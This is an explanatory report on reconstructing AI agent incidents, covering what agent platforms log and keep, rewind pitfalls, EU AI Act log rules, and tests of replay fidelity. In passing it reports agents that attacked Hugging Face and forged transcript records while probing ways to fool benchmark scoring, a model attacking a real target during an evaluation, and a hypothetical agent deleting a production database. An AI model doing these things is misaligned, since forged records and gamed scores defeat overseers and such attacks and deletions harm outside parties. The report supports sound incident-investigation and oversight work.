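METR received the board's entries and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and it interviewed OpenAI researchers. It could therefore trace who had read and written particular messages. But it couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so it couldn't test how those agents would have behaved with a different board. OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

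To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that posted them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. Some transcripts were cut off early, and a small share of the agents' communication went through other channels.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, such as in a server's response. In a test on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors of a few minutes don't matter much for a history of the week, but they do matter for deciding whether an agent had seen an objection before it acted.

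A technical reset returned an agent to an earlier point and erased its recent activity from the transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. A rerun that restored an agent but kept the later board would create the same mismatch.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained false records that the agents had created while testing ways to fool the benchmark's scoring. In some, the transcript showed a different command from the one the computer had run, so anyone who rebuilt the state by repeating the recorded commands would run the wrong ones. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

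## What do agent platforms record, and how long is it kept?

Investigators can restore only what somebody kept. METR could trace messages between the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI still had their transcripts, and the retailer can restore crm-2 only from backups it was already making. Default settings usually determine what is kept, because few people change them with a future investigation in mind. Many of these defaults exist so that an interrupted program can continue, which takes less information than working out why an agent did something.

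### What six platforms save

LangGraph is LangChain's framework for building an agent as a graph of steps. Temporal keeps long-running programs going after a crash, an approach called durable execution. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Inspect is AISI's software for evaluating models. Watasu rents out sandboxes where agents can run commands. OpenTelemetry is a shared standard for how programs report their activity, with conventions for AI agents. The table summarises their documentation as of 2026.

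| Platform | Saved by default | Saved if someone asks for it | Not saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Nothing, except on LangChain's Agent Server | The program's variables after each step, usually including the conversation | Files, databases and outside services |
| Temporal | The input and result of each outside call | Exports of finished histories to other storage | The state of the systems it called |
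| Claude Code | The conversation, and copies of files changed with its editing tools | Longer retention | Files changed by shell commands, databases and outside services |
| Inspect | Messages, tool calls and scores, and the first few raw model requests | All raw model requests, and checkpoints of chosen folders | The memory of running programs, and effects outside the sandbox |
| Watasu | No checkpoint until the user creates one | Files, or the whole machine if the user pauses it | Anything outside the sandbox |
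| OpenTelemetry | Basic facts about each call, such as the model and the token count | The instructions and the model's replies | The state of the systems the agent used |

According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a LangGraph checkpoint contains the program's variables, the names of the steps due next, the time and a link to the previous checkpoint. The developer decides what the variables hold, so if the retailer's agent had kept only the monitor's conclusion, no checkpoint would contain the full response. In its fastest mode, LangGraph writes checkpoints only when a run ends, so a program that crashes partway leaves none. Even the most durable mode can lose the latest checkpoints in a crash. An agent that damages the machine it runs on may therefore leave the least complete record.

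Temporal divides a program into a workflow, which contains the fixed logic, and activities, which contact the outside world to call a model, query a database or send an email. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains that after a crash, another machine runs the workflow's code again from the start. Temporal supplies the recorded result of each finished activity instead of running it again. This is log replay, so it can't continue if the code now requests something that doesn't match the history. The program needs this record to recover, so the record has to be accurate.

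Temporal also caps the history at 51,200 events or 50 MB per run, and any one input or result at 2 MB (*System limits*). A developer has to store larger items, such as a database export, somewhere else, where a different retention period may apply.

Claude Code saves file copies separately from the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding doesn't undo changes made by shell commands or most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. Rewinding also skips files that are symbolic or hard links, and it normally misses edits that the user or another session makes at the same time. If Claude changes a configuration file with its editing tool and then deletes a folder of logs with a shell command, rewinding restores the configuration file but not the logs. Claude Code also creates only one checkpoint per user prompt, so a long task may run hundreds of tool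 calls from one prompt with no restore point between them.

Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK have to turn on file checkpoints. Anthropic notes that restoring files does not change the conversation, so the agent's history still includes edits that are no longer in the files.

Inspect's logs are more detailed, but UK AISI's *Log Files* says they contain raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. For the rest, Inspect keeps the messages in its own format, and an investigator has to trust that it converted them correctly. For most major providers, it also keeps the provider's ID for each request, so the provider can look up the original if it still has it. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, if someone changes an evaluation's settings partway through, the log shows who did it and when, so investigators don't have to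 assume that the starting settings applied throughout.

Inspect's checkpoints are a separate feature that the user has to turn on. By default, Inspect takes a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens that covers each sandbox's home directory, according to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*. Checkpoints always leave out cache folders. Inspect won't restore a checkpoint that contains certain special files, such as programs that run with another user's privileges, and an agent in a hacking evaluation might well create such a file.

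Inspect also deletes the checkpoints once an evaluation completes successfully, unless the user has chosen to keep them. An evaluation counts as successful if the software ran to the end, so by default the checkpoints would be deleted even if the agent had broken into a real company during the test. METR's Hawk platform, which uses Inspect's checkpoints, leaves them off by default, and METR's *Checkpointing & resume* says most current agents don't support them yet.

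Watasu's sandbox copies come closest to copying the world. A checkpoint saves the files, while pausing saves the whole machine, including its running programs. Neither saves anything outside the sandbox, so crm-2 would be missing if the agent reached it over the network.

Huo and colleagues point out that raw agent logs have no standard structure, although tools for analysing failures need one. OpenTelemetry could eventually make records from different platforms easier to compare. But its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the model's replies and its system instructions as opt-in. With the default settings, a trace might show that the retailer's agent called a model at 14:07 and how many tokens it used, but not what the model wrote. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had "Development" status, so the fields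 may change.

### Rewinding after an email or a deletion

Features called "checkpoint", "rewind" or "time travel" usually restore only the program's progress, though the names suggest that the whole situation goes back to an earlier moment. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that replaying from a checkpoint repeats model calls and requests to outside services instead of reading stored results, which suggests that some users expected otherwise.

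Suppose the retailer also has a customer service agent built with LangGraph. A customer, Ms Rossi, asks the company to close her account. The agent reads her row in the customer database, deletes it and emails her a confirmation. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each step. An employee then notices that she had an unpaid order and rewinds the agent to the checkpoint before the deletion.

The agent's conversation now includes Ms Rossi's details and nothing about a deletion or an email. But the database no longer has her row, and she has already received the email. When the agent continues, LangGraph calls the model again. If the model tries to delete the row again, the database reports that there is nothing to delete. The agent never saw that response in the original run, and it might search for a similar name and delete the wrong customer. If it then sends the confirmation, Ms Rossi gets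 a second one.

An investigator who rewinds this agent to find out why it deleted the row faces the same mismatch. If the agent now searches for similar names, it is responding to the missing row, so the search doesn't help explain the original decision. If the workflow had required a person's approval, LangGraph would request it again, and the person answering might now know how the first run ended.

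What goes wrong depends on the platform. In every case in the next table, the agent has already deleted the database row and sent the email.

| Action | The agent's history | The database row | The email |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph replays from before the deletion | Neither action | Still gone, and the agent may try to delete it again | May go out twice |
| Temporal recovers from a crash after both actions | Both actions | Still gone | Goes out once if Temporal had recorded it |
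| A Claude Code user rewinds code and conversation to before the deletion | Neither action | Still gone | May go out twice |
| Inspect resumes from a checkpoint after both actions, with the database inside the sandbox | Both actions | Back again, unless the checkpoint covered the database's folder | Gone from a mailbox inside the sandbox, but not from a real one |

Temporal does best because it returns the program to the point it had reached rather than to an earlier one, and the program's state at that point matches the outside world unless something else has changed. Its weak point is a crash after the mail server accepts an email but before Temporal records the result, because Temporal may then retry the activity and send the email again.

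In the Inspect case, the agent's history is from a later point than the state of its sandbox. Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, runs its setup script and restores only the chosen folders. If the database is in another folder, it goes back to its starting contents, so a row the agent deleted is there again even though the history shows the deletion.

To rerun Ms Rossi's case properly, investigators have to restore the database to the moment before the deletion, redirect email to a server that doesn't deliver it, and only then load the agent's checkpoint. The checkpoint has a timestamp but doesn't identify the matching database backup.

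### What a later reconstruction needs

Ezell and colleagues group the useful information into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Later research on replay supports recording more specific details.

| What to record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and the settings as sent | A general model name can point to a newer version later, and a log may list a setting that the request didn't contain |
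| All the text sent with each model call, including any summary that replaced earlier messages | The model acted on this text, which may differ from the full conversation |
| Each tool's raw response, including errors | The harness may shorten or reformat it before the model reads it |
| Versions of the harness, the tools and the sandbox image | New code may handle the same response differently |
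| The time of each request and response | Investigators use it to order events and choose the moment to restore |
| Random seeds, and the position in each random stream | Two identical copies of the data can otherwise behave differently |
| Identifiers of snapshots and backups, and positions in database logs | They connect a step in the run to a copy of the world |
| The account the agent used and its permissions | A substitute account needs the same permissions |
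| Messages from people and other agents, and when the agent read them | A message that arrived after the decision can't have influenced it |

Investigators can easily overlook a summary because a readable conversation looks complete without it. Anthropic notes that when a Claude Code user asks for a summary, the original messages stay in the transcript. Investigators can use those messages to find what the summary left out, but they also need the summary itself to rerun a later step. According to Anthropic, the transcript can also include the system prompt, tool definitions, request parameters and instruction files. Codex users have less to work with because part of what replaces a long conversation is encrypted.

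Snapshot identifiers would probably take the least extra storage to record. For the deletion of crm-2, an entry of a few dozen bytes could contain the time 14:07:31, the position in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log and the identifier of the latest sandbox snapshot. Investigators could then load the matching copies without comparing invoice numbers. The identifiers are useful only while the copies exist, so a company has to keep its backups at least as long as the identifiers.

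Even a perfect record of the agent's run would leave out the wiki page it never opened and the network setting that caused the monitor's false report. Investigators would need the wiki's revision history for the page and the vendor's own records for the setting.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storing every model request in full is wasteful, because the harness resends the conversation each time. If each step adds b bytes, the requests for n calls take up

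b(1 + 2 + … + n) = b·n(n + 1)/2.

If each step adds 5 KB to the conversation, saving the full conversation at every call takes about 226 MB over 300 calls, whereas storing each message once takes 1.5 MB. A developer who passed the full conversation to each Temporal activity would reach the 50 MB limit after about 140 calls. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses its logs more, and UK AISI reports that logs from typical agent benchmarks take up a tenth of the space. The savings are much greater for longer tasks.

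Text therefore takes up little space, and snapshots account for most of the storage. According to Daytona, another sandbox provider, the checkpointing system Crab takes a snapshot only if the agent's last turn changed something that recovery needs, such as a file or a running process. This works well for recovering the sandbox. But if the agent deletes a database on another server and nothing changes in its own sandbox, Crab would not take a snapshot at the moment investigators will care about most.

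Detailed records can also expose secrets. Claude Code writes everything that passes through a tool to an unencrypted transcript. If it reads a file of passwords, the passwords go into the transcript, where only the computer's file permissions protect them. Inspect encrypts its default sandbox snapshots, but its alternative archive format is unencrypted. Anthropic suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time, which reduces the exposure but also destroys evidence sooner.

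A company can replace each secret with a consistent label before storing the log. If every use of one access key appears as KEY-1, investigators can see that the agent used the same key twice without being able to use it themselves. But the text of a secret can influence an agent. A key that begins with "prod" suggests that it opens a production system, and a rerun with KEY-1 would lack that clue. The company therefore needs to keep such parts in the label or store the original secret encrypted, with the decryption key available only for investigations.

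Customer data is harder to handle because it is often what the agent was working on. Tool responses from crm-2 would contain names, addresses and orders, and data protection law limits how long the retailer may keep them. Replacing the real records with invented ones protects privacy, but the invented records may lack a detail the agent acted on.

UK AISI warns that retrying an Inspect evaluation from its log runs code that the log names, and advises users to retry only logs they trust. If the agent could have written to its own log during an incident, investigators should read the log first and retry it only in isolation.

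### Retention and discovery

According to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage*, Anthropic keeps Claude Code conversations on its servers for five years for consumer users who let it train on their data, and for 30 days for other consumer users and commercial customers on standard terms. Some organisations have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts and replies after responding, though it may keep a session for up to two years if it flags a policy violation. Anthropic's Fable models require retention by default, so these organisations may not be able to use them. Anthropic may therefore keep the record of an accident longer for a hobbyist than for a company whose production systems the agent damaged.

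By default, Claude Code deletes the transcripts and file copies it stores on the user's computer after about 30 days. It keeps file copies for only the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, so a busy session can lose its earliest copies sooner.

The same software can have different retention periods on different installations. Tracecat, a platform for automating security work, uses Temporal to run its workflows. Tracecat's *Temporal retention* lists 24 hours for two installation methods and 30 days for a third. An administrator may not know which applies until somebody needs an old run. Temporal Cloud keeps the histories of finished workflows for at most 90 days. Customers who need them for longer can copy them to their own storage, as described in Temporal's *Workflow History Export*.

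The next table shows when a record from a run that ended on 15 January 2026 would expire under several of these periods.

| Retention period | Where it applies | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Watasu checkpoints by default; some Tracecat installations | 16 January 2026 |
| 30 days | Claude Code's local transcripts and Temporal Cloud by default | 14 February 2026 |
| 90 days | Temporal Cloud's maximum | 15 April 2026 |
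| Six months | The minimum for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act | 15 July 2026 |
| Two years | The maximum for sessions that Anthropic flags under zero data retention | 15 January 2028 |

An incident can go undiscovered for longer than that. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target during an evaluation, and Anthropic didn't find the incident until August. Anthropic says it had already scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three other incidents on July 30. That scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while collecting transcripts for METR. Records kept for any of the first four periods in the table would have expired by August.

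Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept transcripts that nobody had a particular reason to keep.

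*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives one reason for the delay. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews 2% of its runs at random, an incident confined to one run has a 98% chance of not being reviewed. Anthropic has since added a classifier to its evaluations that detects unexpected internet access as it happens, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Finding an incident that early makes it easier to reconstruct, because the sandbox may still exist and outside services have had little time to change.

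A company could keep text for a year or more and save snapshots only around risky actions, such as deletions, payments and changes to permissions. This would cover crm-2 at a modest cost. It would miss incidents in which the harmful action looked ordinary, so it makes sense to also keep snapshots from a random sample of runs. Once an incident is suspected, the company has to stop automatic deletion on every system involved. Claude Code's cleanup, Temporal's retention period and a sandbox's expiry date are separate settings, and outside vendors have their own.

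### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

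Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider generally has to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for deaths and infrastructure failures, and then investigate. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

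These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on the text of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73, which is in a different chapter, still starts on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are also postponed, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

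The Act barely covers external state. Article 12 requires logs of events in the AI system's operation, but not copies of the databases or web pages that the system used. The most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the time of use, the reference database against which the system checked a face, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't clearly require anyone to preserve the database's contents from that day.

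Article 73 similarly protects the AI system but not its surroundings. The retailer's agent probably isn't high-risk, because cutting storage costs isn't one of the listed uses. Even if it were, the article wouldn't stop the monitoring company from correcting the network address or the retailer's engineers from overwriting what was left of crm-2. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it doesn't mention copies of the outside world either.

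## How can one tell whether a reconstruction is faithful enough?

A company with good backups and logs can rebuild much of the situation its agent faced, but investigators still need evidence that the result matches the original. Most of the original world is gone, so they can compare only specific things, such as the outcome or the rows of a database. A copy that matches on one of these can still differ in ways that affect the agent.

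### Four tests of fidelity

The weakest test is whether the reconstruction ends with the same outcome. If investigators repeat the retailer agent's recorded commands in a restored copy and crm-2 is gone at the end, the copy passes. But it would pass even if the restored monitor showed the connections correctly, because the delete command works whatever the monitor shows. *Debug Determinism*, by Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues, sets a higher standard for ordinary software: a useful replay has to reproduce both the failure and its root cause.

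| Test | What has to match | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same final verdict | The outcome or grade | Anything that didn't change the outcome, including what the agent read on the way |
| Same printed outputs | Every response the agent received | Data that no response displayed |
| Same database contents | Every row of every table | State outside the database, such as the position in a random stream |
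| Same behaviour under a further action | The response to a new action, and the changes it makes | The effects of actions that nobody tried |

The tests get stricter down the table, but passing a stricter one doesn't guarantee passing a weaker one. Two copies can have identical rows even though one printed different text. Khatchadourian explains that passing one comparison guarantees passing a coarser one only if the first includes the information the second checks. Two runs that called the same tools in the same order must have used the same set of tools, but they may not have reached the same decision. In three of his test cases, a model called the same tools in the same order every time, but its decision varied.

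*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives a simple example of hidden state from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that runs models against simulated services and compares the services' public data with a reference. The simulated file system treats its current folder as private data, so the comparison skips it. A copy that is in the wrong folder passes until a later command depends on the folder. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, built such a copy on purpose. It passed the public check, but when told to create a file, it put the file in the top-level folder instead of the original one.

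### Copies that agree with each other but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often a snapshot passes a fingerprint check but still behaves differently from the run it came from. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark with grid-based tasks, and wrote their own software to save and restore its state. A fixed program, given the right answers in advance, chose every action in place of a model and retried failed calls, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from a model's varying output.

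They first checked that the fingerprints worked. With random tool failures switched off, five restored copies had identical fingerprints in every state they tried. When they changed a single field in a saved state, the fingerprint detected the change in all 45 attempts. This shows that the fingerprint covers the data in the snapshot, but it can't show whether the snapshot left something out.

They then made either 5% or 20% of tool calls fail at random. They tested 24 states, covering six subject areas, short and long tasks, and points one-third and two-thirds of the way through each task. For each state, they compared the pattern of successes and failures after the snapshot. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the pattern differed in the main version of the experiment, which gave each state its own random seed.

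| Comparison | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Live run and a second run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by prefix re-execution | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies with each other | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a snapshot that includes the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades, in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

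The result comes from the random number stream. Suppose a call fails whenever the next random number is below 0.20, and the seed produces 0.61, 0.35, 0.44, 0.83, 0.07 and 0.52. The live run used three numbers before the snapshot, so its next call draws 0.83 and succeeds, and the one after draws 0.07 and fails. A restored copy has the same seed but starts again from the beginning, so it draws 0.61 and 0.35, and both calls succeed.

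Every copy starts at the same wrong position in the stream, so they all draw 0.61 and 0.35, and comparing more copies with each other won't reveal the error. To find it, investigators need a reference that doesn't come from the snapshot, such as the original run's continuation or a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions. Repeating the actions also restores the stream's position. A fingerprint-matching check like the one in *Occamy-1.0* detects only differences in the data that the fingerprint covers.

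A copy can also match the live run by luck. At the 5% failure rate, the restored snapshot behaved like the live run in 15 of 24 states, although it was drawing from the wrong part of the sequence. Failures were rare enough that both runs had the same pattern. One matching continuation is therefore weak evidence that a copy is faithful, especially if the random events that matter are uncommon.

The final grade never changed because the program retried each failed call until it succeeded. An investigator who looked only at grades would have concluded that every snapshot was perfect. A real model might not retry. If the retailer's agent received an error from the monitor instead of a report, it might look for the information in the company wiki or go ahead without it.

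The experiment doesn't measure how often such differences would change a model's behaviour, since no model took part. Even if the 24 states were a random sample, finding zero differences would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp chose the states deliberately. They added the version with separate seeds after seeing results from a single fixed seed. That earlier version produced only four distinct live runs across the 24 states, and the snapshot differed from the live run in 18 and 24 states.

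### Live-versus-restored controls and replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by restoring a state and changing its history should report a replay certificate. This is the measured rate at which the restored state agrees with a reference, under a stated way of choosing actions. Investigators measure it with a live-versus-restored control, in which they continue from the restored state without editing the history and compare the result with the continuation of the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined several existing methods that restore a state and change its history, including those of Shah and of Min and colleagues, and found none that reported this rate.

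The evidence needed to show that a reconstruction is faithful enough depends on the claim it supports. An exact claim might be that this run would have spared crm-2 if the report had been correct. For such a claim, the restored and original continuations must match step by step when both use the same actions and random numbers. Investigators set the required agreement rate beforehand. Hosted models often can't meet this standard because their output varies.

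For a claim about the distribution of outcomes, investigators choose a measure, such as the share of continuations in which the agent deletes the database. They need to show that the live and restored states differ on this measure by less than a margin they set beforehand. This takes many continuations from each state.

A snapshot that doesn't save the position in the random number stream can't support any claim about what would have happened in one particular run, but it may be good enough for claims about the distribution of outcomes. In a version of the experiment without fixed seeds, the restored snapshot differed from the live run in 11 and 19 of the 24 states. Two live runs differed from each other about as much, in 13 and 18. The missing position probably doesn't matter for the distribution if each continuation draws fresh random numbers anyway.

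Unedited reruns that involve a model can depart from their log even after a nearly exact restoration, as many of Gonuguntla's controls did. Such a departure therefore does not prove that the restoration failed. Investigators need to know how often two runs from the true state would differ, and compare that rate with how often runs from the restored state depart from the log.

The amount of variation also depends on where the rerun starts. Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that rarely succeeded when restarted at the agent's first irreversible action. When they restarted the same runs at random steps and repeated the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Since their restoration was exact, the successes came from the agent choosing differently afterwards. A control is therefore most useful if it starts at the same step as the experiment.

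Pakhomov and Nijkamp add two requirements that make a certificate harder to inflate. Investigators should count failed and abandoned restorations, since a 100% agreement rate among the rest could hide many failures. They should also introduce a known error and confirm that the comparison detects it.

### An audit of 71 failed runs

Liu and Lu tested how much the choice of check affects which runs count as reproducible. They used AppWorld, which *ProST* (2025) describes as nine simulated applications, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The applications store data on about 100 fictional users in 101 database tables. An agent writes code that calls the applications' 457 functions, and the grader checks whether the final database meets a list of conditions.

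The audit covered all 71 failures among 147 archived runs by an agent using a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each failure, the researchers opened a fresh copy of AppWorld and reran the archived code without calling a model. One version of the rerun used the settings declared for the original runs, including a random seed of 123 at the start. The other also reset the random generator to 123 before every step. They ran each version twice in separate processes, for a total of 284 attempts.

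A run passed the full check only if both attempts matched the archive on every printed output, all 12 files of database changes, the verdict, and the number of tests passed. Of the 71 runs, 42 passed with the declared settings, and 68 passed when the generator was reset before each step. The next table shows how many runs matched under weaker checks.

| What had to match the archive | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
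|---|---|---|
| Verdict and test counts | 70 | 70 |
| Verdict, test counts and database changes | 66 | 70 |
| All of these and the printed outputs | 42 | 68 |

The gap is 26 runs under the full check, 4 when printed text is ignored, and zero when only the verdict counts. One long run did not finish within the time limit under either setting, so its final state is unknown.

Most of the rejected runs had failed on text that had no effect on the final database. AppWorld gives each login token, the code that proves a user has logged in, a random expiry time, so the printed token changes if the random number generator is at a different position. This affected 25 of the 29 runs that failed under the declared settings. When Liu and Lu let the archived code continue past the mismatch, 24 of the 25 reached the same database changes and verdict as the original. Resetting the generator left two text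 differences, both variations in Python's error messages.

Repeated logins were the clearest sign that a run would fail the full check. Of the 30 runs with at least two login requests, only 1 passed with the declared settings, compared with 27 after resetting the generator. All 41 runs with fewer logins passed both ways. Longer runs and those using several applications also failed more often, but every run with several applications had repeated logins, so these figures don't show which factor caused the failures. Studying only the 42 runs that passed with the declared settings would mean studying mostly short, simple ones.

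Printed differences can matter when a model is rerun, because the model might react to a changed token and its next command could then differ from the one in the log. The archived code was fixed, so it couldn't react in this way.

In the other four rejected runs, the outputs and verdicts matched but the databases didn't. Liu and Lu compared the rows themselves, to rule out a difference only in how the software had written the change files, and found differences in the phone application's users, text messages and password-reset codes. Each set of settings again produced the same rows both times, but the rows from one set didn't match the archive.

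The result can also depend on when investigators make the comparison. AppWorld's grader redirects some internal references to another copy of the database, so changes exported after grading may come from the wrong copy. This would have cut the passes from 42 to 35 in the first group and from 68 to 58 in the second. When Liu and Lu exported from the original database, all ten affected runs in the second group matched again. Saving the state before running the grader avoids the problem.

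### Further actions that separated matching states

One run, with 65 steps and 20 logins, passed the full check under both sets of settings, and every database row was the same in the two reconstructions. Liu and Lu used this run to test whether a further action would reveal a difference.

The researchers had both reconstructions send a password-reset code to the same email address. Both returned the same success message, but the Spotify and Gmail data differed afterwards because each reconstruction had generated its code from a different position in the random stream. When the researchers gave both the same random seed just before the request, the difference disappeared. They repeated the test and got the same result. Both codes would presumably have worked, so the difference matters for an exact replay but not necessarily for a claim about typical outcomes.

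A second test revealed a difference that changed what the program could do. The 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but the same token every time when the generator was reset before each step. In each reconstruction, the test program logged out using its current token, then tried to read data and add a row to a playlist table using the first token from the run. Both requests succeeded under the declared settings because the first token still worked. In the other reconstruction, logging out had cancelled the only token, so AppWorld rejected both requests.

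The database comparison couldn't have caught this, because AppWorld keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory. To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu made both reconstructions log out with the first token, and both then rejected the requests. When the reconstructions logged out with a different token, both accepted the requests, although a technical failure left only one complete pair of results for this second test.

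The password and token tests show that a state can pass every check on the record and still respond differently to a new request, but they don't show how often this happens. Liu and Lu chose the run because it helped explain the mechanism, and they note that the audit covers only one agent and one old version of AppWorld. They also don't know exactly how the original program handled its random generator, so resetting it before every step is an experimental setting that matches the archive better. In a small check on BFCL, 12 runs matched on everything Liu and Lu compared, but they had picked those runs to cover different tools rather than at random.

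Their advice is to report results for several checks instead of just calling a run "replayable". For the retailer, a report could state that the restored crm-2 matched the backup in every row, that 38 of 40 recorded responses matched, and that nobody tested the restored access key on any action outside the log. Readers could then judge whether the gaps matter for the conclusion.

### Choosing a tolerance in advance

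Investigators should decide how much disagreement they will accept before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a difference trivial when the rerun supports the explanation they favour, and to keep repairing the reconstruction when it doesn't.

The tolerance should depend on the size of the effect they want to measure. Suppose an experiment finds a difference of d percentage points between the deletion rates with the false and the correct monitor report. If errors in the reconstruction could shift each rate by up to m points, the true difference could be as small as

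d − 2m,

before allowing for chance. In the retailer example, the agent deletes crm-2 in 80% of unedited continuations and 10% of those with a correct report, so d is 70. Even with errors of 10 points in each rate, the difference would still be at least 50. If d were only 15, the same errors could account for all of it.

The live-versus-restored control measures the error only for the unedited condition. The original world never contained a correct monitor report, so the edited run has no live run to be compared with. Investigators have to argue that the error is about the same in both conditions, which is more plausible when the edit is small and the agent behaves similarly afterwards.

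A reconstruction should exactly match the original on any fact that the agent's decision might depend on, but it can differ in timestamps or the order of log lines. A database with 99.99% of its rows intact is not faithful enough if the row identifying crm-2 as the live system is missing, because that is the one fact that could have stopped the agent.

### How many continuations a comparison needs

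Finding no significant difference between live and restored runs doesn't show that they are equivalent. If the agent deletes the database in 8 of 10 live continuations and 6 of 10 restored ones, a standard test finds no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the difference in deletion rates runs from about −19 to +59 percentage points, so the reconstruction could be badly wrong. To show equivalence, the whole interval has to fall inside the chosen margin.

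Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a planning formula. If the outcome has probability p and there are n independent continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size m at the usual 5% significance level, m has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × (2.8/m)².

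With p = 0.5 and a margin of 5 points, the required sample is 0.5 × (2.8/0.05)² = 1,568 continuations on each side, close to their estimate of about 1,500. Proving equivalence takes about a third more continuations, even if the true rates are identical, because both ends of the confidence interval have to fall inside the margin.

| Margin | Continuations per side to detect a difference of this size | Continuations per side to show the difference is smaller |
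|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,568 | about 2,100 |
| 10 points | 392 | about 525 |
| 20 points | 98 | about 131 |

If the deletion rate is near 80%, about a third fewer continuations are needed. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed, whatever the deletion rate. Twenty continuations are enough to detect a 70-point effect, but not to show that a reconstruction is accurate to within 10 points. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have proposed, but not run, an experiment with 288 starting states and three repetitions of each condition. They calculate that it could detect differences of 8–10 points, and say an earlier draft wrongly gave 4–5.

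The formula counts independent continuations, so each copy needs its own random seed. Runs from similar tasks tend to have similar results, so a study that combines many tasks needs more runs than the formula gives.

### When nobody can continue the original run

In most incidents, investigators have only one continuation of the original run and can't produce another. This means they can't measure how often the agent, starting from the true state, would have deleted crm-2. They therefore can't obtain a full distributional certificate unless they can build an independent reference, for example by prefix re-execution. They can still check the restored world against the record.

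The most direct check is to replay the later steps of the original run. Suppose the investigators restore an isolated copy of the retailer's systems to 13:50, before the agent queried the monitor. They can then issue the commands recorded from 13:50 onwards and compare each response with the log. This is a live-versus-restored control in which the recorded commands replace the model, so it tests the restored world but not the model's choices.

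Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, used a similar check to rebuild the starting files and software of real coding sessions when only the logs were left. AI agents restored the files whose contents appeared in a log, downloaded public ones and inferred the rest. The researchers then repeated the recorded tool calls in order, and a model gave each result a score mₜ from 0 to 1 for agreement with the original. The replay score is the average over the n scored calls:

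replay score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)/n.

Of 143 sessions, 132 produced a score. The mean was 0.9175, and 119 sessions scored at least 0.8. In a separate check of the rebuilt files, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 reconstructions.

A reconstruction can have a high average score even if it gets the most important response wrong. If the retailer's agent made 200 calls and only the monitor's false report was reproduced incorrectly, the reconstruction would score about 0.995. The score is also partly circular, because the agents copied file contents from the log and the check then compared those contents with the same log. Investigators can reduce this problem by building the reconstruction from some of the recorded responses and testing it on the rest.

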